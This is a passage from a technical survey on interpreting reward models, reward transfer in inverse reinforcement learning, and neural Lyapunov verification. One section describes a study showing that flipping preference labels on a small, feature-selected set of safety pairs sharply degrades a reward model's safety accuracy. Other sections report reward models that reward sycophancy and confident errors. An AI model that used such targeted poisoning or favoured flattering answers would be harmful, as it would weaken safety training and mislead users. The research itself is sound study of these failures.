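Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could steer the rewards. They picked the feature most associated with safe responses in RM-Bench, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose. All other scores, including those for the rejected answers to the same questions, hardly changed. Part of this result follows from the formula, since changing a weight by Δ changes each score by Δz, where z is the feature's activation, and z is zero when the feature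 is inactive. The experiment does show that the feature is active on good answers to safety questions in a second dataset. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on the altered reward.

### Finding safety features, then poisoning and cleaning the data

An autoencoder can also examine an existing reward model without becoming part of it. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, most of them about safety, and then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations. To find the features related to safety, they added up how strongly each feature fires on the chosen responses (h⁺) and on the rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

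$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. Suppose C is 20. A feature with totals of 30 and 10 gets 20/60 = 0.33, while one with totals of 3 and 1 gets only 2/24 = 0.08, so C keeps features that rarely fire from reaching the top of the list. GPT-4o then rated the leading features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features that it rated 5, and counted those with positive s as safe and those with negative s as unsafe.

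These features give every preference pair a score. Each response has a value, which is the strength of its safe features minus that of its unsafe ones, per token. The pair's score is the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's value. A high score means that the chosen response looks much safer than the rejected one. In one pair with a score of −2.28, a user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught. The response marked as chosen gives advice, and the rejected one recommends against it.

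To test the scores, Shi and colleagues poisoned the training data by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in the highest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models. For comparison, they swapped the labels of random pairs, or of pairs chosen by the gap between the reward model's two scores. After swapping 5% of the labels, accuracy on RewardBench was as follows:

| Pairs swapped | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
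|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping labels on pairs ranked by the safety features lowered safety accuracy the most and did not lower chat accuracy. Swapping 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1. Ranking the pairs by GPT-4o-mini's scores instead and swapping 5% left safety accuracy at 91.9, so the features captured something that GPT-4o-mini's scores did not.

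Cleaning had a smaller effect. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Removing more pairs brought no further gain. In the smaller model, accuracy after removing random pairs varied between 91.2 and 93.0, so chance may explain some of the improvement.

These experiments show that the 32 features as a group track what the reward model learns about safety, but not that each description is right, because the method uses only the sign of s and the rating. For instance, feature 11702 counts as unsafe and has the title "harmful or unsafe content", yet both GPT-4o and a human annotator describe it as firing on text about *avoiding* harm, so someone who read only the title would misunderstand what the reward model penalizes. In one of its example pairs, the rejected response refuses to explain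 a move in the video game *Dark Souls* on safety grounds. The feature may be detecting needless refusals, which would explain why it fires more on rejected responses.

Shi and colleagues also ran a small steering test on feature 3389, which GPT-4o describes as refusing harmful activities and discouraging violence. Multiplying the feature's strength by five raised the scores of chosen responses by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs.

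### Searching for a rubric that imitates a reward model

Autoencoders require access to a model's activations. ARGO, which Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, developed at OpenAI, needs only the reward model's scores. It searches for a rubric that makes a language-model judge choose the same responses as the reward model. The objective is

$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\text{rm}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x),\ \text{llm}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

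Here rm and llm are the probabilities that the reward model and the judge assign to the first response being better, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. If the reward model assigns 90%, the divergence is zero when the judge also assigns 90%, 0.23 when the judge assigns 60%, and 0.79 when the judge assigns 30%.

Rubrics are text, so the search uses reinforcement learning on a language model that writes them. Each round has four steps:

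1. The language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, with criteria and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs, and the rubric's score is how closely the judge agrees with the reward model.
3. A reinforcement-learning update makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. The program reviews the round's attempts and rewrites the prompt for the next round to include what worked and what didn't.

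Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. One learned from Population A, people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from Population B, experts who know OpenAI's policies better. The best rubrics differed in several ways:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Main criteria | Addresses the request directly and produces something concrete | Gives exactly what the user asked for, accurately and with few extras |
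| Inaccuracies | Tolerated if minor and the answer is concrete | Penalised, especially invented details and false claims of having done something |
| The user's premise | Accepted, in a confident tone | A targeted question is better than a guess |
| Caution | Penalised if the user invites speculation | Short refusals preferred, under 60 words |

The rubric for Population A revealed mild sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, and a risk of rewarding confident errors. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so some of the contrast may come from the material rather than the people. In a separate test on web pages, the rubrics showed that a reward model trained on people's aesthetic judgements gave more weight to content and layout than to whether the page worked. It scored one page higher despite its broken buttons.

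The rubrics for Population B became simpler during training. In the first 200 steps, they contained many overrides, such as a cap on the total score for any response with an invented citation. Between steps 200 and 600, they assigned percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After that, most of the caps and weights disappeared, and agreement with the reward model improved. The later rubrics are easier to read, but they don't show how much each criterion counts, because the judge decides that.

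On new pairs from Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's scores were about 76% accurate, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, which gives the search a clearer target. They do not state whether the 64% measures agreement with the reward model or with the users. If it is the reward model, the first set of rubrics had an advantage because they were trained and tested on the same kind of labels. If it is the users, their choices may just be harder to predict.

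An accuracy of 76% means that on about one pair in four, the judge prefers the response that the reward model scores lower. Some of these may be near ties. In others, the reward model may respond to something the rubric doesn't mention, or the judge may apply a criterion differently. Some of the agreement isn't due to the rubric, because a capable judge with no instructions would share many of the reward model's preferences. The rubric is therefore a partial description of the reward model. It can alert a reader to a preference for confident answers, but the absence of length from the rubric is weak evidence that the reward model ignores length.

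### Descriptions as predictions

A good description of a feature should let a reader predict which new texts will activate it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SteerRM* of a description that would not. They were looking for features that respond to Markdown, the markup that produces bold type, headings and lists. Feature 10175 is automatically described as responding to "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", but its strongest examples all contain the double asterisks that mark bold type, including one that only puts two people's names in bold. From the description, a reader would expect the feature to fire on a plain-text list of a house's selling points and not on a name in bold.

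A plausible label can also omit a feature's less obvious triggers. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) links one feature to procedural language such as "formula" and "remember", but the feature also fires on common function words, and the paper calls its interpretation suggestive.

A fair test of a feature's description would give someone only the description and ask them to predict the feature's activity on new texts. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues report such a test. Shi and colleagues had people rate 500 random features for relevance to safety, and over 80% of the ratings exactly matched GPT-4o's. But the people and GPT-4o saw the same example texts, so the agreement shows only that they judged those examples similarly. The examples may not represent everything that activates the feature.

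Explanations of single decisions have a similar problem. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model preferred one response to another, and checked each stated reason by rewriting the responses. If the reason is right, adding the behaviour it names to the losing response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the winning response should lower the winner's score. Across three reward models, GPT-4o's reasons passed both tests 35–38% of the time, and those from explainers trained on the results of such tests passed 38–48% of the time. A correct explanation can still fail, because a rewrite can accidentally change other things.

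He and colleagues also measured how well the explanations predict which response the reward model prefers, and the trained explainers scored 82–92%. The explainer's input includes which response won, so its explanation can give away the winner without identifying why the reward model preferred it. An explanation can therefore look convincing, and even predict the outcome, when the reward model was responding to something else.

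### Repeating the extraction

Autoencoder training starts from random values, and different sets of directions may reconstruct the activations about equally well, so a second run could produce different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

The experiments by Shi and colleagues don't rule out the possibility that the features found in a reward model depend on the particular autoencoder used. They repeated the poisoning of the smaller model with autoencoders of 8,192 and 32,768 features. After they swapped 5% of the labels, safety accuracy was 65.0 and 68.4, compared with 71.8 for the standard size. All three autoencoders found features that can pick out safety-related pairs, but each may have found different ones. Until someone compares them, "this reward model has a feature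 for data privacy" could be a fact about one run of the autoencoder as much as about the reward model.

The same doubt applies to rubrics. Sodhi and colleagues show parts of one top-scoring rubric for each population, but another rubric with different criteria might imitate the reward model just as well. A criterion that appears in many independent searches would be much better evidence of what the reward model rewards.

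### The unexplained remainder of a score

In SARM, the feature terms add up exactly to the score, but some features fire too rarely to get a description, and others have only vague descriptions. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much of a typical score comes from features with reliable descriptions. The sum also starts with features taken from halfway through the computation, so it doesn't explain why a feature fired.

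When an autoencoder is used only to examine a reward model, its features don't account for all of the score. Sun and colleagues measured the discrepancy by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and scoring the same responses again. In the ten lowest layers, the score changed by between 0.65 and 1.14 on average. A change of that size can reverse the ranking of two closely scored responses, unless both scores shift by the same amount. In higher layers, the score changes became erratic. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the original language model, not on the reward models, and they attribute the poor fit in the higher layers to the way reward training alters those layers. An autoencoder trained on the reward model itself, like that of Shi and colleagues, might fit better.

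The undescribed part of the reward matters more once a policy trains against it. Suppose the described features contribute 4 points to a typical score and everything else contributes 1, so the description accounts for 80% of that score. If the policy then finds unusual responses for which everything else contributes 10, most of their score comes from the undescribed part.

### Editing a reward and training on it

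If a feature's description is correct, removing the feature should remove the behaviour described and little else. Sun and colleagues tested this with formatting. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and set to zero the ten features that differed most strongly and consistently between the two. They then tested six reward models on RM-Bench. Average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the hard questions, where the wrong answer is well formatted and the right one is plain. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy questions, where formatting favours the right answer, and by 1.0 point where both answers have the same format. We would expect this pattern from a reward model that relies less on formatting.

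Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder edit, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations. This did much worse, reducing overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to chance. Separating the activations into features therefore made the edit more precise.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) compared suppressing a selected set of features with suppressing 200 random ones. The two performed similarly on paraphrased responses, so any benefit there cannot be attributed to what the selected features mean.

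A feature can play different roles in different reward models, so knowing when it fires is not enough to predict what removing it will do. Sun and colleagues suppressed formatting features they had found in one reward model in another, called Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on the hard questions rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its accuracy on the easy ones fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and its average fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Suppressing features selected on Tulu itself had raised the average to 68.1%. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu also uses the transferred features to judge clarity or structure.

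All these edits changed a reward model's scores, but none of the experiments then trained a policy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained one using a rubric. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria. They kept 89 that varied in their experiments and learned a weight for each from rankings that language models made using the constitution. To steer a model, they changed a few weights by hand, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt from a fixed pool, and fine-tuned the model on those responses.

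The trained models mostly changed as intended. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones by the same amount shifted all three tested models towards conservative positions, even on topics left out of training. This had little effect on how harmful their responses were. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. Gaebler and colleagues also found that the learned weights rewarded sycophancy. After they penalised it, the models' responses depended much less on users' stated opinions.

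This is better evidence that readable rewards can be edited than any change in a benchmark score, but it comes from favourable conditions. The criteria were defined from the start, so there was no risk of describing them wrongly later. Choosing from a fixed pool also tests the reward less severely than reinforcement learning, in which a policy can move towards responses unlike any in the pool. For rubrics that ARGO extracts from a reward model, Sodhi and colleagues say it is still unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion would lead to a better policy. They propose testing this directly by editing a learned rubric, training a policy with it, and checking for both the intended change and new failures.

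## When a learned reward carries over to new dynamics

Engineers often learn a reward in one environment and use it to train a new policy in another with different dynamics. They expect this to work better than copying the expert's policy, because a reward describes the goal. This works only if the learned reward is right about things that the expert's behaviour in the first environment could not show.

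### A perfect fit that fails after a swap

In state s, an agent can take action a, which leads to X, or action b, which leads to Y. One more step ends the episode, and there is no discounting. The true reward is 1 for taking a and 0 for everything else. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by potential shaping, with a potential of −3 at X and 0 elsewhere:

| | True reward | Learned reward |
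|---|---|---|
| Taking a | 1 | −2 |
| Taking b | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving X | 0 | 3 |
| Leaving Y | 0 | 0 |
| Total for a, through X | 1 | 1 |
| Total for b, through Y | 0 | 0 |

Both paths have the same totals under the two rewards, so no number of demonstrations in this environment can tell the rewards apart.

If a instead leads to Y and b leads to X, action a is still best under the true reward, earning 1 to b's 0. Under the learned reward, however, a earns −2 and b earns 0 + 3 = 3, so a policy trained on it takes b and has a regret of 1.

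A potential of p at X adds p to the reward for a and subtracts p from the reward for leaving X. After the swap, a earns 1 + p and b earns −p, so the right action has the higher learned reward only if p is above −½. The demonstrations don't restrict p, so whether the reward transfers depends on which value of p the learning algorithm happens to produce.

Making the reward depend on the destination as well as the action doesn't solve the problem. The learned reward then needs values for "a leading to Y" and "b leading to X", but neither happens in the first environment, so the data don't determine either value.

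### Why no method can guarantee transfer in general

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. Even if a learner knows exactly how the expert behaves under one set of dynamics, some reward functions that fit this behaviour will disagree about the best policy under any different set. Some will even rank policies in nearly opposite orders. This is true even if the dynamics differ only slightly and in a single state.

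The theorem requires a model of the expert in which behaviour stays the same whenever a change to the reward leaves the expected reward of every state and action unchanged under the first dynamics. The three standard models meet this condition. One is a perfectly optimal expert, and the other two are noisy experts who take better actions more often. The theorem allows any reward function, including one that depends on the next state.

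Skalse and Abate illustrate the result with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of the three rightward moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each of the two diagonal moves. Both average 1 for trying to go right. If leftward moves get the same values with opposite signs, the two functions give the same average reward for every action. But on a grid that isn't slippery, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

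Changing the discount rate causes a similar problem. Suppose a learned reward adds 90 to the true reward for entering a state and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. The two changes cancel when γ = 0.9, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, but when γ = 0.95 they leave a penalty of 5 for visiting the state, which can easily outweigh the true reward.

The result is less worrying when the dynamics change only slightly. If the agent slips onto each diagonal only 1% of the time, the second reward function must give 99 for a diagonal move to keep the average at 1. So two very similar environments can lead to opposite conclusions only if the learner considers extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate also point out that restricting the set of reward functions can remove some of the ambiguity, provided the true reward is in the restricted set. Requiring rewards to depend only on states and actions isn't enough,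 because the example with X and Y uses a reward of that form.

### Two experts under different dynamics

Most of the positive results assume a noisy expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. If an expert without this noise always chooses action *a* over action *b*, the learner can infer only that *a* is at least as good as *b*. With noise, the learner can also infer how much better *a* is from how often the expert chooses it. For example, if the bonus has weight 1 and *a* is better by 1, the expert chooses *a* with probability σ(1) = 0.73. The behaviour of a single noisy expert determines a reward over states and actions exactly up to potential shaping.

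A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics can remove this ambiguity. In the example, suppose the second expert works in the environment with swapped destinations and also takes action a 73% of the time. If her reward were the shaped one, a would be worse there by 5, and she would take it less than 1% of the time. A few demonstrations are therefore enough to reject a potential of −3, and with enough data the learner can reject every potential except zero.

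In 2022, Paul Rolland and colleagues gave a general condition for when two experts are enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it as

$$\text{rank}\big[\,E - \gamma P^0,\;\; E - \gamma P^1\,\big] = 2|S| - 1$$

Here |S| is the number of states, P⁰ and P¹ contain the transition probabilities of the two environments, and E is a matrix that copies a state's potential to each of its actions. Each matrix has one column per state, which shows how the reward changes with that state's potential. The rank is the number of independent columns among the 2|S| in total. Adding the same constant to every reward is a form of shaping in both environments, so at least one column is always redundant. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, this is the only redundancy, and the two experts determine the reward up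 to a constant. In a process that never ends, such a constant doesn't affect which policy is best under any dynamics.

### How different the two environments must be

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies exactly. With finitely many demonstrations, two environments can satisfy the condition and still be too similar to help. Suppose the second environment swaps the destinations only 1% of the time. Under the true reward, the expert still takes action a with probability 0.731, compared with 0.719 under the shaped reward. This gap exceeds two standard errors only with more than 5,000 demonstrations.

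Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a more extreme example with two states, one good and one bad. In the first environment, actions have no effect on where the agent goes. In the second, one action in one state has a tiny effect. The rank condition holds however tiny this effect is. But an expert with almost no influence acts almost at random whatever her reward is, so the exact opposite of the true reward fits her behaviour nearly as well as the true reward does. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to leave the good state, a policy trained on the opposite reward leaves it as often as it can.

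They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The shaping changes for one environment form a subspace, the equivalent of a plane in many dimensions. Two such subspaces always share the constant direction, so the first angle between them is zero. The next angle, θ, measures how far apart they are otherwise, and it is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. Suppose each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Then under any dynamics, a policy trained on the learned reward has a regret of at most

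$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where c is a constant that depends on the environment and on how random the expert is. Demonstrations from one expert confine the learned reward to a strip around the true one. If two strips cross at a wide angle, their overlap is small, but if they are nearly parallel, it is long and thin. For the same fit, the guaranteed error is about 66 times larger at 10° than at 90°.

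The constant is so large that this guarantee is nearly useless in practice. With two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a standard amount of randomness, the error bound is more than a trillion times ε̂, even at the widest possible angle. The bound is even larger if the expert is less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and note that they describe the worst case.

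Their experiments support the role of the angle. They learned rewards on a windy grid from two simulated experts, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned rewards worked better under a south wind and in a grid with rotated action directions.

They also prove a local result for a single expert. If a new environment is close enough to the expert's that even the largest angle between the two subspaces is small, the learned reward transfers with a small error. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the local result limits the size of the rewards, which excludes extreme values like the 99 in the slippery grid. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, drop the assumption of a noisy expert and estimate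 the whole set of rewards that make the observed policy optimal. They also guarantee transfer to environments that are similar enough to the original.

### Choosing where the expert should demonstrate

If some pairs of environments are much more informative than others, choosing them deliberately makes sense. A robotics lab can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a table, but each demonstration needs a skilled operator. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner pick one environment from a finite set in each of n rounds. The learner then receives m demonstrations from a noisy expert.

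They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ. In the example with X and Y, the two features "took a" and "passed through X" are enough. The true weights are (1, 0), and the shaped reward has weights (−2, 3).

The method measures how much an environment can teach the learner with an *information matrix*, the second derivative of the best achievable value with respect to the weights. For any direction in which the weights might change, this matrix shows how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond. The matrices for the two environments in the example are

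$$\mathcal H_{\text{original}} \approx 0.2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal H_{\text{swapped}} \approx 0.2\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the original environment, only the sum of the weights affects behaviour, so the matrix is zero in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. The directions with non-zero information form the environment's *identifiable subspace*. After the swap, only the difference between the weights affects behaviour, so the two environments together identify both weights.

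Learning then proceeds as follows:

1. In a warm-up phase, the learner cycles through all the available environments.
2. After each round, it fits the weights to all the demonstrations so far. It also adds up the information matrices of the environments it has used.
3. The total defines a *confidence ellipsoid*, a region around the estimate that contains the true weights with high probability. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with a lot of information and wide in directions with little.
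4. For each environment, the learner compares the information that one more round there would add with the information it already has, in the direction where this ratio is largest. It picks the environment with the highest ratio.

Suppose the learner has seen 100 demonstrations in the original environment and one in the swapped environment. It has 100 times as much information about the sum of the weights as about their difference, so the ellipsoid is ten times as long in the direction of the difference. The ratio is 0.01 for another round in the original environment and 1 for another round in the swapped environment, so the learner picks the swapped environment.

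Villin and colleagues also prove that, once the warm-up has collected enough information in every identifiable direction, the regret in an environment is at most that environment's ratio times the squared size of the ellipsoid. The guarantee for the learned reward is therefore weakest in the environment where a demonstration would teach the learner most, and choosing that environment for a demonstration lowers the worst-case regret.

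After n rounds, the regret in every available environment is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of identifiable directions across all the environments, and d⋆ is a related measure that also reflects how much the demonstrations vary. The bound requires the warm-up to take at most half of the rounds, and it stops improving once m exceeds a certain batch size. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner cycled through all of them for the whole budget, the analysis would give a bound that grows with their number, because many rounds could go to environments that teach it nothing new.

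For an environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term, a bias that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It depends on how much the best policy in that environment relies on directions that none of the available environments identify, so reducing it requires adding a suitable environment to the set. In the example, if the learner can use only the original environment, the bound for the swapped one includes this term, because the best policy there depends entirely on the difference between the weights.

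The identifiable subspace of an environment depends on its features and dynamics but not on the true weights. Anyone who knows the dynamics of a new environment can therefore check, before collecting any demonstrations, whether the bias there is zero. This check is a practical advantage over the general impossibility theorem, which shows only that some rewards will fail.

### Five times fewer demonstrations

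Villin and colleagues tested the method on small simulated problems. In one, an agent had to reach one of three goals in a 49-cell maze, and the learner could choose among 100 mazes. Without a warm-up, the active rule needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case regret that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. With a warm-up lasting a third of the budget, the method caught up after about 60. The fivefold saving therefore comes from a version the theorem doesn't cover. The length of the warm-up the theorem requires depends on the unknown true weights, so the experimenters had to choose a length themselves.

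The active rule often picked mazes with no solution. If walls block every goal, the expert wanders at random through the open cells, and the learner can infer that those cells are all worth the same. A person collecting demonstrations would probably discard such a maze as useless.

Another test used randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations in ten training environments, the worst-case regret over 1,000 new environments was as follows (multiplied by 100):

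| Method | Training environments equally different | Training environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method, without guarantees | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's policy in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

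Active choice makes little difference when all the environments are about equally different, because cycling through them already works well. It helps more when some environments are nearly redundant and others are unusual. The last two rows show that a learned reward does not always transfer better than a policy. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, copying the expert's behaviour worked better in new environments than learning her reward.

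### What the list of features decides

The known features matter as much as the choice of environments. In the example, a learner could use either feature alone or both together. With demonstrations only from the original environment, the results are these:

| Features | Weights that fit | Choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Took a | 1 | a, which is correct |
| Passed through X | 1 | b, which is wrong |
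| Both | Any two that add up to 1 | a if its weight is larger, otherwise b |

If "took a" is the only feature on the list, a single expert is enough. The learned reward cannot contain a shaping term at X, because no feature refers to X. The person who wrote the list has removed an ambiguity that the demonstrations could not. If both features are on the list, the ambiguity returns because they always occur together, like the person and the dog in the self-driving example.

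If "passed through X" is the only feature on the list, the ambiguity also disappears, but the learned reward is wrong. The true reward depends on the action, so no weight on X can express it. The learned reward still fits the demonstrations perfectly, and more demonstrations from the same environment would only increase the learner's confidence in it. Adding the swapped environment would at least expose the mistake, because it requires a weight of −1 while the original requires 1, and no single weight fits both.

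This is why all of Villin and colleagues' guarantees depend on the true reward being a weighted sum of the listed features. Their bias term covers directions that can't be identified from the environments, but not features missing from the list. Their experiments don't test the effect of missing features, since the simulated experts' rewards use only the listed ones.

A longer list of features is safer but needs more demonstrations. When actions have deterministic outcomes, d⋆ is proportional to d_U, so the bound grows with the square of the number of identifiable directions. Villin and colleagues suggest replacing the listed features with the last hidden layer of a neural network. Nobody would then have to write a list, but a person would find it much harder to judge whether the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of the layer's outputs.

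Many methods restrict the reward to depend only on the state. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, a widely used method, learns such a reward with one network and a shaping term with another. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, claim that a reward learned this way from one expert transfers to all dynamics if rank(P − I) = |S| − 1. Here P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, and I is the identity matrix. They use random matrix theory to argue that large environments almost always meet this condition.

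The rank condition doesn't guarantee that a learned reward will transfer. In an example with three states, every action has a 50% chance of leading to state 1. Otherwise, action a leads to state 2 and action b leads to state 3. The true reward is 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere, so the expert always takes a, and the matrix has the required rank of 2. But she can't affect how often she visits state 1, so a learned reward can give that state any value, say 10, without changing the best policy. In a new environment where the agent can choose between states 1 and 2, this learned reward makes it choose state 1, which has a true reward of 0. A state-only reward can transfer only if we can infer from the expert's choices how she values each state, which is a stronger requirement than the rank condition.

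### When the expert is not optimal

All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert's behaviour follows from her reward. Villin and colleagues, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, extend their guarantees to small departures from the assumed behaviour by adding an error term that depends on how far the expert is from optimal. More demonstrations don't shrink this term, because the expert keeps making the same mistakes.

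Some errors are harmless in one environment but not across several. Suppose an expert chooses less randomly than the learner assumes, taking action a 88% of the time instead of 73%. The learner concludes that action a is better by 2 instead of 1, which changes the scale of the reward but not the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong assumption about the amount of randomness always preserves the ranking of policies in the training environment, and that for the two standard noisy models it is the only kind of error that does.

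Now suppose the expert in the original environment acts with the expected amount of randomness, and the expert in the swapped environment is more careful. The learner infers that the two weights add up to 1 and differ by 2, so it gives "took a" a weight of 1.5 and "passed through X" a weight of −0.5. It mistakes the second expert's greater care for a dislike of X. This error could change the learned policy in an environment where one action leads to X and the other to Y.

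Mistaken beliefs about the dynamics are harder to allow for. If a driver slows down because she wrongly thinks the road is icy, a learner that assumes she knows the road is dry will conclude that she likes driving slowly. Skalse and Abate prove that however small an error of this kind is, the learned reward can be far from correct. As in their transfer theorem, the proof allows any possible reward, including extreme ones.

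Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. If action a is better than action b by 0.01, a noisy expert chooses it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worse by 0.01, she chooses it 49.75% of the time. This result looks more severe than the error terms in the other two papers because Skalse and Abate measure how well the rewards agree regardless of their scale. The wrong action in this example is only 0.01 worse than the right one.

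People depart from the standard models in systematic ways. They tend to discount the future hyperbolically, which makes them especially impatient about the near future, and many avoid risks that a reward-maximiser would take. Researchers can build these habits into the assumed model, or try to learn the model and the reward together. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that learning both from the same behaviour, with a preference for simple explanations, always allows degenerate solutions. A learner needs some assumption that can't be derived from the behaviour to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

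## Guarantees that do not need readable features

Some guarantees apply to a learned function whether or not anyone understands it. Potential shaping is one example, because its proof works for any potential function. Formal verification, transfer bounds, random sampling and conformal prediction also provide guarantees that work for neural networks. Each covers a different kind of change and requires an exact model of the system, an assumption about the reward, or random samples of the cases the function will face.

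### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers want to know whether a system, such as a robot arm with its controller, will settle at a chosen resting state, written as 0. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x). A *Lyapunov function* V meets three conditions in a region around the resting state:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other x.
- ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other x, where ∇V is the gradient of V. This means that V falls as the system moves.

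V has the same role here as a descending heuristic in planning. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), engineers usually design Lyapunov functions by hand, as energy functions that reflect the system's physics. A neural network can replace the hand-designed function because a computer can check the three conditions even if no one knows what V measures.

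For example, suppose x changes at the rate −x + 2y and y at the rate −y, and let V = |x| + 3|y|. Wherever x and y are both positive, V changes at the rate −x + 2y − 3y = −x − y, which is always negative, and similar calculations work for the other combinations of signs. Y needs the larger weight because |x| + |y| can rise. At the point (1, 2), x grows at a rate of 3 and y falls at a rate of 2, so |x| + |y| rises at a rate of 1.

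Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, automate this process of guessing, checking and correcting. Their networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the region into pieces and is linear on each of them, just as |x| + 3|y| is linear on each quarter of the plane. The loop has five steps:

1. Train V on sampled states, with a penalty for violating any of the conditions.
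2. List all the pieces on which V is linear.
3. Evaluate V at the corners of each piece. A linear function is lowest at a corner, so if V is positive at every corner other than 0, it is positive everywhere else too.
4. Find out whether V falls throughout each piece. The gradient is constant there, so only f varies. The program divides the piece into smaller parts until it proves that V falls or finds a state where it doesn't.
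5. Add any states that violate a condition to the training data and return to step 1. If there are none, V is a Lyapunov function.

The result covers every state in the region, not just the sampled ones, except for a tiny box around 0 that extends 0.000001 in each direction. These are some of the systems that Yarbrough and colleagues certified:

| System | State dimensions | Linear pieces | Time (seconds) |
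|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 37 | 11 |
| Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection | 3 | 10,868 | 43 |
| Two-jointed robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 3,010 | 3,194 |
| Epidemic in a network of ten groups | 10 | 107 | 77 |

None of the three rival tools that Yarbrough and colleagues tested could certify the robot arm. On the epidemic model, the best rival exceeded the one-hour limit at eight dimensions. The number of dimensions is a poor guide to difficulty, since their own method took about 40 times as long on the arm as on the epidemic model with ten groups. They also prove that checking such a network is co-NP-complete, so in the worst case their method takes exponential time. All these systems are far smaller than a robot that takes camera images as input.

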